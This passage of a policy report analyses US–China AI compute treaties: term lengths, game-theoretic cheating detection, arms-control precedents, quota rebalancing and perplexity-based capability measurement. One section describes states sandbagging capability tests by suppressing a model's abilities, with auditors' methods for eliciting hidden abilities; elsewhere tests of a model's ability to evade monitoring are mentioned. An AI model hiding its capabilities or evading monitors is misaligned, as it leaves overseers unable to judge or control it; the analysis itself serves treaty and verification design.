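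The parties could start the term only once both had certified that inspections worked, though a state that benefited from delay might then withhold its certification. They could also put a sunset clause on the quotas but let the inspections continue. Each government would then still see what the other was building after the quotas expired, and they would not have to set up inspections again if they negotiated new ones.

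### How much time there is to answer cheating

The term formula assumes that both states obey the treaty. A government also has to consider whether it would discover cheating soon enough to respond. Gan studies this question for a pause in which two AI powers stop all research into stronger models but continue safety research, while their stocks of chips keep growing.

Let U be the leader's capability and V the follower's, on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As long as the follower is behind, it advances according to

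dV/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(V)/φ(0) + δ · (U − V).

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at pace a and speeds up at rate γ as compute accumulates. The parameter φ measures how much more productive research becomes as models improve. The rest is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap each month.

Gan takes two targets from the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If that research ran at a constant pace, the catch-up time would be

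ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

If compute doubles every six months, δ must be 10.6 percent a month to fit these targets. Diffusion then supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research is very slow, at about the pace a state with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could achieve. These numbers describe a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan did not estimate them from data.

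The next step is a game in which each government decides whether to keep the pause or break it secretly. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, and an open race is worth 1. If one state cheats without being caught in time, it receives 3.2 and the state that waited receives 0.6. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other state restarts its research and both receive 1, as in an open race.

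A state gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. The less time the follower needs to overtake the leader, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32 percent. Both states will pay for it only while their payoff of 2.5 from complying, minus the cost of monitoring, is higher than their payoff from a race. With Gan's assumed costs, they will not pay if the follower needs less than 6.9 months to overtake the leader.

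| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Value of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, although the pause was meant to last 36 months and the capability gap hasn't changed. This happens because compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts in the second year has far more chips than one that starts on the first day. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

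The date depends heavily on the other assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for cheating to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the period shortens to 10.9 months. A verified promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader lengthens it to 25.5 months, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable.

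Gan also counts the cheating as successful as soon as the follower passes the paused leader, which may be too strict. In the same scenario, a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI better than any human scientist. So the 18.9 months apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it to attack. Gan considers one review date at a time and doesn't model repeated renewals.

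Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the states would refuse to pay for it. When the two are equal in both compute and capability, cooperation lasts 12.4 months if a cheater would need a 12-month lead for it to be decisive, and never begins if a six-month lead would be enough.

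This matters because a quota ratio of 1.2 makes the rivals much more alike than they are in Gan's main example. Suppose the quotas grow in that ratio, compute doubles every six months, and a follower six months behind gets nothing through diffusion. Gan's formula then gives a catch-up time of 4.8 months at the start, which is too short for cooperation at the assumed cost. At half that cost, cooperation would last about six and a half months.

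Frozen quotas would prevent this, because a secret programme that used only the follower's permitted chips would be no stronger in the third year than in the first. The same follower would need 6.6 months to catch up whenever it started, and the pause would hold if monitoring cost about 5 percent less than Gan assumes. Growing quotas keep the lead short when both states comply, but they also reduce the time to respond when one of them cheats. Hidden chips and better algorithms would shorten the response time even under frozen quotas.

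Gan's model also supports short terms. In the main example, a follower that cheated undetected from the first day still couldn't overtake the leader during a pause of less than 12 months. Because compute would have grown in the meantime, a second pause would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to be equally safe, and a third shorter than about 6.5. Inspectors would also have to establish at each renewal that the follower hadn't already started a secret programme.

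### What happened to arms treaties with end dates

Apart from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the closest precedent for a short agreement with unequal quotas is the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* describes it as explicitly temporary, with a five-year term. The agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,618 on land, 1.5 times the United States' 1,054. The United States could accept this because it was ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile, which the agreement didn't count.

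When Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, it asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same overall ceiling for both countries. The first agreement's short term made an unequal ratio acceptable for a while, then gave the side with the smaller quota a chance to demand parity. A country that is behind in AI could likewise accept a smaller compute quota for a short term and hope to negotiate an equal one when it expires.

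SALT II, the replacement, took seven years to negotiate, two more than the term of the original agreement. When the original limits expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to them. The Senate never ratified SALT II, yet Just Security notes that both sides largely observed it until 1986. Limits can therefore outlast their legal end date if neither side sees much advantage in breaking them. Compute limits might be less likely to last this way, because having more chips helps a country develop better AI, while having more missiles doesn't help it invent better missiles.

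New START had a longer term and equal limits. According to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026), the United States and Russia negotiated the treaty in 2010 and extended it in 2021, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. They extended it two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the conflict over Ukraine. The treaty permitted only one extension and expired on 5 February 2026.

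New START failed as politics and technology changed around it. Its quotas were equal, so a widening gap between them can't explain the failure. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* calls arms control "a product of its time" and traces the treaty to the improvement in American-Russian relations in 2009. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) points out that the treaty didn't cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or the exotic Russian systems that appeared after it took effect. Any new treaty would have to deal with those systems.

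That article favoured keeping the limits for one more year, but the White House wanted a new, modernised treaty that could last a long time. No new treaty was ready, so the limits ended. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the two countries now have no agreed limits on strategic weapons for the first time in over 50 years. Expiry also made a quick build-up possible, because there are roughly 3,500 warheads in reserve, by RAND's estimate. Governments could deploy those much faster than they could build new ones, just as they could switch stored chips back on after a compute treaty expired.

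The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied much more heavily on sunset clauses. Its main limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last about ten years, and its limits on enrichment level and stockpile size were to last 15. Some inspections would continue for longer. The aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that this lead time could shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15, once Iran had better centrifuges and fewer limits. This resembles Gan's model, in which a state obeys the agreement and still gets closer to a successful breakout.

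Opponents of the deal objected to its end dates from the beginning. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he called the sunset provisions unacceptable. The deal had operated for little more than two years, and its main limits still had most of their terms to run. He had other reasons for withdrawing, including Iran's missiles, but the withdrawal shows how an end date can weaken an agreement long before it arrives, if one side expects its rival to be stronger by then.

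Research on a wider range of treaties suggests that states use end dates as insurance. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a fixed duration when the future was uncertain and when they were risk-averse, and less likely when renegotiation was burdensome. The study doesn't establish that fixed terms make cooperation last longer.

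Koremenos has also studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members agreed to an initial term of 25 years because some were unsure how the treaty would affect them. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A compute treaty could also start with a trial term, but 31 months would probably be too short to show whether a large gap would develop. Even if software improved threefold a year, it would improve only 17-fold in that time.

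### Why Plan A's designers expect their own deal to decay

Plan A allows for the serious possibility that its agreement will collapse. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* gives this risk as one of the main reasons for not proposing a complete and lasting halt to stronger AI. It notes that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years, and says that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. If the race is going to resume, the summary favors having that happen early and under good conditions.

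Astral Codex Ten adds a technical reason why the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city may eventually need only the equipment of a university department. Neither country could then be confident that its rival wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Preventing this would take very intrusive controls or a general slowdown in economic progress. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

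According to Friedman, the designers put the chance that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If the risk is constant, that is 6.3 percent a year. A 31-month treaty would then have an 84 percent chance of lasting its full term, while a deal that had to hold from 2029 until 2040, as in the scenario, would have about a 49 percent chance. Constant risk is assumed for convenience, and the designers' reasons suggest that the risk would rise as hidden projects progressed and the necessary hardware got cheaper.

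Friedman thinks that inspections can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule when technology, leaders and relative power have changed. He recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and a required notice period before withdrawal. This resembles a series of short treaties, and it would leave both countries free to race in everything the early agreements didn't cover.

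Restoring a failed agreement may be much harder than extending one that still works. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult. A state also can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. If states returned to a compute treaty after a two-year lapse, the old quotas might allow systems far more dangerous than before. A short term is therefore riskier than it looks if either side expects to let the treaty end and negotiate a new one later.

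Plan A tries to make a collapse less dangerous through a scheme called mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each government would expect its rival to try to seize the data centres built near the rival's territory, so it would destroy its own chips there first. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* notes that the case for building so many data centres depends on this threat being reliable. If it worked, neither state could use the compute it had accumulated under the treaty in the next race.

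Friedman objects that valuable and deliberately exposed data centres would invite seizure or sabotage, and that a false alarm could lead a government to destroy its own. A fixed end date would increase these risks, because both sides would know when the danger was greatest. It might be safer to require surplus chips to be dismantled in stages, under inspection, before the treaty expired, so that neither government had to decide on the last day whether to destroy its own data centres.

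## Periodic rebalancing of quotas

Renewing a short treaty at the same ratio lets the follower fall further behind with every term. Rebalancing changes the ratio while the treaty is in force, so a follower that signs for a smaller quota knows when, or on what conditions, its share will grow. This could make an unequal start acceptable to a government that would refuse to stay in second place permanently, as Goldstein and Salib argue China's would.

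### Schedules, swaps and measured gaps

A treaty could lower the leader's quota on a schedule that ends in parity, for example from 120 to 100 in yearly steps of 5 while the follower stays at 100. The two states could also swap quotas on set dates, so that each has the larger quota half the time. A more ambitious treaty could tie the quotas to the lead, taking 10 units from the leader's 120 for every month it is ahead. Or the parties could agree only to hold a review conference in a certain year and leave the result to bargaining.

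The next table illustrates how these rules would affect the lead. It omits the conference because its result can't be calculated. The table assumes λ = 0.5, an equal start and no diffusion. Because the quotas now change, it gives the lead in months of research at a quota of 100.

| Rule | Lead after 30 months | After 60 | After 90 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas frozen at 120 and 100 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
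| Yearly steps to parity | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Swap every 30 months | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 10 units off for each month of lead | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the swap, the state with 120 units works 1.095 times as fast for 30 months and gets 0.095 × 30 = 2.9 months ahead. Its rival then has the same advantage for the same time and catches up at month 60. This holds whether research is speeding up or slowing down, because by month 60 both states have covered the same distance along the same path.

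The order of the turns matters, though. The state that goes first is always either ahead or level, and if a decisive capability comes within reach during its turn, the other state never benefits from the swap. Cutting the first turn to 15 months and keeping later ones at 30 would be fairer, because each state would then lead by at most 1.4 months. Swapping every six months would keep the lead below 0.6 months. But frequent swaps amount to equal quotas of 110 each, and a leader that had insisted on a larger quota would notice that it was keeping only the lead it had at signing, which swaps neither increase nor remove in the long run.

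Parity has the same limitation. Once the quotas are equal, the lead stops growing, but the follower can't close it without diffusion or a period with more compute than the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the treaty is meant to erase that within two years. While the leader does 24 months of research, the follower has to do 30, so it must work 1.25 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower needs 1.25² = 1.56 times the leader's quota, or about 56 percent more. The same calculation gives these ratios for other cases:

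| Lead to erase | Within 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 6 months | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| 9 months | 3.06 | 1.89 | 1.56 | 1.32 |

The results depend heavily on λ. Erasing a six-month lead in two years takes 25 percent more compute if λ is 1, and 144 percent more if it is 0.25. Copying also reduces the extra compute needed. If it removes 2 percent of the lead each month, 43 percent more compute is enough at λ = 0.5.

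A leader is unlikely to accept the ratios on the left of the table. If the leader started with 120 units and the treaty kept the combined total at 220, erasing a six-month lead in two years would leave the leader with about 86 units and the follower with 134. The follower would also have to give up its advantage after the two years. If it kept 56 percent more compute, it would pull ahead by three months a year, recreating the original problem with the roles reversed.

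A rule tied to the lead keeps adjusting quotas indefinitely, but it doesn't bring the lead to zero. In the example, the quotas become equal when the leader is two months ahead, so the lead settles there. Taking 20 units from the leader for each month of lead would halve that to one month. The rule is also very harsh on a leader that signs with a large lead. At the original rate, a leader six months ahead would drop from 120 units to 60 on the first day.

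### Hiding capability to earn quota

If the follower gains compute by being behind, it has a reason to look further behind than it is. It could do this by deliberately performing poorly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the follower always conceals two months of its progress. The rule keeps cutting the leader's quota until the measured lead is two months, at which point the real lead is zero. If the follower conceals four months, it ends up two months ahead while appearing to be two months behind, and the rule never corrects the error.

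The leader also gains by looking weaker, because it loses less quota when its measured lead is smaller. If both states hid the same amount, the errors in the measured lead would cancel, but each government would know less about what its rival could do, which works against the treaty's aim of reducing fear.

A state could keep its best model out of the test or submit one with some abilities suppressed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a check for a similar problem among companies. Auditors would read the training code and data, then run extra training designed to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. This could expose a suppressed ability in a model the auditors have, but it wouldn't help with a model they don't know exists.

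Penalties would have to be large to deter concealment. Suppose successful concealment gains a state 20 units of compute for a year, and inspectors catch one attempt in four. The expected gain is 0.75 × 20 = 15 units, so a state that is caught would have to lose more than 15 / 0.25 = 60 units for a year to make cheating an expected net loss.

The best response is to use rules that don't depend on measuring progress. With a swap or a schedule, the quotas change on a fixed date, so a state can't gain compute by deliberately failing a test. But a fixed calendar can't respond to a breakthrough that puts one side a year ahead. A treaty could combine the two approaches by following the calendar unless the measured lead exceeded, say, six months. Hiding a few weeks of progress would then usually achieve nothing, though a state would still be tempted to do it when the lead was close to six months.

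### What perplexity can and can't measure

A public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows why even two honest governments would struggle to agree on the size of the lead. The exchange concerned limits that companies might adopt for safety, but a treaty that tied quotas to capability would need the same kind of measurement.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

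loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both are better. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity is also measured on a continuous scale, which a quota formula needs.

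Converting that number into months of lead is harder, because the rate at which loss falls has changed. OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A difference of 0.02 between two states' models would equal a lead of 11 months at the old rate and 1.5 months at the new one. If a rule moved 10 units of quota for each month of lead, it would move 95 more units using the old rate than using the new one.

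Perplexity also leaves out a large part of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it.

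The figures Kaplan used, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), support the objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Suppose the leader's best model were GPT-4.5 and the follower's were o3. Under a treaty that measured loss, the follower would count as behind and receive more compute, although its model scored 12 points higher.

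The omission matters over long periods too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the finished models improved enormously. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, open-weight reasoning models still improve 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a measure based only on perplexity would miss about half of their progress.

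Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could very easily worsen its loss figure without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be highly capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might find it much harder to judge a developer that changed how it divided text into pieces, or trained the model to predict several pieces at once. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

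As competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic each have an interest in which measure becomes the standard. But they disagree less than their rivalry suggests, because Pachocki also wanted measurements besides perplexity and listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's general capability and its ability to evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

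Two states' loss figures are comparable only if they are measured on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare a shared dataset fairly easily, though keeping it secret from both sides would be harder. Inspectors could avoid converting loss into months by keeping sealed copies of each state's earlier models. They would test the follower's best current model on secret tasks, find the oldest of the leader's models that did equally well, and take that model's age as the lag.

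The measured lag would still depend on the tasks tested. For open-weight models, it is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. At 10 units of quota per month of lag, that difference would shift 40 units, twice the original edge. A treaty could reduce the damage from such errors by using the median of several tests and moving no more than 5 units at any review.

### Getting the leader to hand over compute

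A rule that needs no measurement can still fail if the leader refuses to carry it out. In the swap, a leader that gives up its 20 extra units at month 30 is level with its rival at month 60, while a leader that refuses is 5.7 months ahead. This is the commitment problem again, because the follower accepted the smaller quota in return for a promise that the leader has good reason to break.

Smaller steps make refusal less tempting. A leader that skipped a single yearly cut of 5 units would gain about 0.3 months over the following year, and the follower would know at once that it couldn't rely on the rest of the schedule. The follower could then leave the treaty having lost very little. With one large transfer after 30 months, it would discover the leader's refusal only when it was 2.9 months behind.

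The two states could also let a third party hold the compute that is due to change hands. Each state would keep 100 units at home, and another 20 would be in a neutral country, where an operator would give access to one state for 30 months and then to the other. If the leading state refused to swap, it couldn't keep using the chips without the operator's help. Neither state would want to do its most secret work there, so 20 units in the neutral country would probably be worth less than 20 at home. The host would also come under pressure from both governments, so it would need to be a country that neither could easily intimidate.

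Chips could enforce the date if they needed a digital licence to keep running and the licence for the extra 20 units expired on the day of the swap. Similarly, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let the treaty's governing council remotely disable chips when it can't verify compliance. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners get around remote controls, so inspectors would have to be on site for some years.

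The voting rule could determine whether rebalancing happens. In the draft, the council can order a state that has broken the agreement to give up AI hardware. But its active decisions require consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto its own punishment. Each could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under a rebalancing clause, the transfer would have to happen on schedule unless both states agreed to stop it.

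### Warships and IMF quotas

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of rivals agreeing to unequal quotas. Its eventual limits on the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. Scher and colleagues note that the limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of these ships.

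Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total. It accepted 60 partly because the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from building new fortifications at many of their western Pacific bases, which made it harder for their larger fleets to operate near Japan. A follower might likewise accept a smaller compute quota if the treaty limited what the leader could do with its advantage.

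The treaty set a schedule for bringing Britain and the United States to parity. Britain first kept 22 capital ships totaling 580,450 tons, and the United States kept 18 totaling 500,650 tons, a tonnage ratio of 1.16. Rules for replacing old ships would bring both fleets to 15 ships by 1942. In 1930, the two countries agreed to cut to 15 immediately. Britain had already accepted that the United States would be its equal, so neither side had much to gain by resisting.

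AI chips last only a few years, so a compute treaty could use the same method. If a fifth of the leader's 120 units wore out each year and it could replace only 19 of those 24, its total would fall to 115 after one year. The leader would lose its advantage without switching off or surrendering any working chips. This would be too slow for a state that wanted to erase a six-month lead in two years, but it suits a gradual schedule.

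Japan had no such schedule. The treaty did provide for a conference, about eight years after it took effect, to consider what changes new technology might require. The London conference of 1930 served that purpose. It gave Japan parity in submarines and almost 70 percent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but it did not change the 5:3 ratio in capital ships. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave the required two years' notice that December, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

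A schedule that brought Japan closer to parity might have kept it in the treaty for longer, but probably not for good. By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and officers who opposed any naval limits had gained influence. A rule for changing quotas can help with a state that objects to its quota, but it does little about one that has decided to expand by force.

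The naval powers also competed in whatever the treaty didn't limit. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the navies started building many ships of about that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to settle the matter. Kaplan describes the same behaviour in his warning about reinforcement learning, where companies put their effort into the part of training that a limit doesn't cover. Japan also prepared for the end of the treaty while it was still in force. In 1934 its designers began work on the Yamato class, battleships nearly twice the permitted size.

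The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has reviewed its members' quotas for decades. A member's quota determines how much it contributes and most of its voting power. The IMF's governors must review the quotas at least every five years. They rely partly on a formula that gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy.

The IMF's quota formula is only advisory, however. Changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5 percent, enough to block any change alone. A member's quota also can't change without that member's consent. In 2010 the governors agreed to shift more than 6 percent of quota shares towards growing economies. The reform took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it, and raised China's share from 4.0 to 6.4 percent. The next review ended with no increase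 in quotas. The following one, completed in December 2023, proposed raising every quota by 50 percent, which left the shares unchanged even though China's share under the formula was about twice its actual share.

Regular reviews therefore do little for a rising member when those who would lose share can block the result. With only two states, a consensus rule lets the leader veto any change. The 2010 reform passed partly because it doubled the total, so a country could lose share and still have a larger quota than before. A compute treaty could similarly hold the leader at 120 and raise the follower from 100 to 120. This would achieve parity while raising the combined total by only 9 percent, if the cap allows that increase.

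### Limits on the research itself

Rebalancing lets the research loop continue and is meant to keep both states at the same point in it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would slow the loop instead. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than developers used for some well-known models in 2025, and it restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on designing more efficient AI chips and on improving how they are made. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

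Suppose such a ban cuts research to a tenth of its old speed in both states, with quotas still frozen at 1.2 to 1. After five years the leader is 5.7 months ahead at the new pace, which is equivalent to about 17 days of research at the old pace. If software would otherwise have improved threefold a year, the leader's software is 1.05 times as efficient as the follower's instead of 1.7 times. The follower could ignore a gap that small, so the quota ratio would hardly matter.

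Cheating would matter far more. If the follower secretly kept 20 percent of its old research speed while the leader kept 10 percent, the follower would be 1.8 times as fast as the leader despite its smaller quota. Inspectors would therefore have to detect research that takes little compute and leaves few traces.

Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to what is forbidden. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods from an approved list. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. That is few enough to monitor, but they also cite the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences.

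The plan dates from 2025, when models didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can automate a large part of that research, a treaty must control how states use them as well as how they train them, and that this would need more intrusive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it. Monitoring a few hundred scientists would be a poor safeguard if a state could run thousands of automated researchers in a data centre.

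A less severe approach is to limit only the compute that goes into making AI more capable. The parties would then need a definition of capabilities research that a lab couldn't avoid by renaming its projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one for companies in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work escape, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Ignoring low-compute activities makes the rule easier to apply, but it could miss important discoveries, since some innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no compute.

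### A ceiling that rises for both

Plan A's shared ceiling limits the two states' models instead of their research. Suppose each new level takes the follower 12 months to reach. With a quota ratio of 1.2, the leader reaches it in about 11 months and then waits. Its lead is never much more than a month and disappears each time the follower catches up.

This depends on the ceiling staying in place until both states have reached it. The follower could then delay the leader by working slowly or by pretending it hadn't reached the ceiling. If the ceiling rose on fixed dates instead, a follower that hadn't reached it in time would start the next stage behind.

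The leader can also keep making discoveries while it waits. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. After five years with a ratio of 1.2, the leader could have 5.7 months' worth of methods that the follower lacked, even though their models looked equally good. It could use them as soon as the agreement failed, or a spy could steal them. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms too, or lift the limits gradually. Under the research transparency in Plan A, both states would have most of the same unused methods. This would remove much of the difference between them, but both could still advance very quickly if the deal collapsed.

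A shared ceiling needs capability tests as much as a quota rule does, and both sides have a reason to make their models look weaker. One advantage of a ceiling is that inspectors only have to decide whether each model is above or below a line, not how many months apart the two states are.

### Who decides

A critic of Plan A objects that the plan provides no way to decide when the ceiling rises. In the critic's view, it describes in detail how governments would monitor and could destroy each other's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, countries ban a training practice because most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic calls this half a deal. Governments normally sign agreements to narrow what they will have to bargain over later, and the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling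 disputes is one example.

The critic adds that the threat of destroying each other's data centres can't fill the gap. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Warnings of dangerous AI would instead come from experts who often disagree, so a government might reasonably fear that its rival would use the threat over an unrelated issue.

One of the plan's designers replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that open research and a mutual threat would be a large improvement even if governments handled everything else case by case. That may be right compared with an unrestricted race, but it is less persuasive for quotas, because a follower that was losing bargaining power would do worse at each review.

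The draft by Scher and colleagues specifies more procedure. A technical body proposes changes to the limits. Its director can make urgent changes immediately, but these lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines suit a treaty meant mainly to stop dangerous projects, but they don't help a follower that wants a higher quota, because the leader can veto any lasting change.

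A treaty with rebalancing could combine the draft's deadlines with a different default. The text ratified by both states would set the dates and amounts, and each transfer would go ahead unless both agreed to postpone it. The technical body would decide only questions of fact, such as how many units a new chip counts for. If it missed its deadline, the transfer would go ahead using the most recent agreed figures, so neither state could stop it by prolonging the argument.

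Even a rule that works perfectly would make the two states more evenly matched, and Gan found that closely matched rivals have less time to respond when one of them cheats. Inspections would therefore need to speed up as the quotas converged. If they couldn't, the parties might prefer to stop the schedule at 1.1, where the lead grows by only about 0.6 months a year, and put the effort into monitoring instead.
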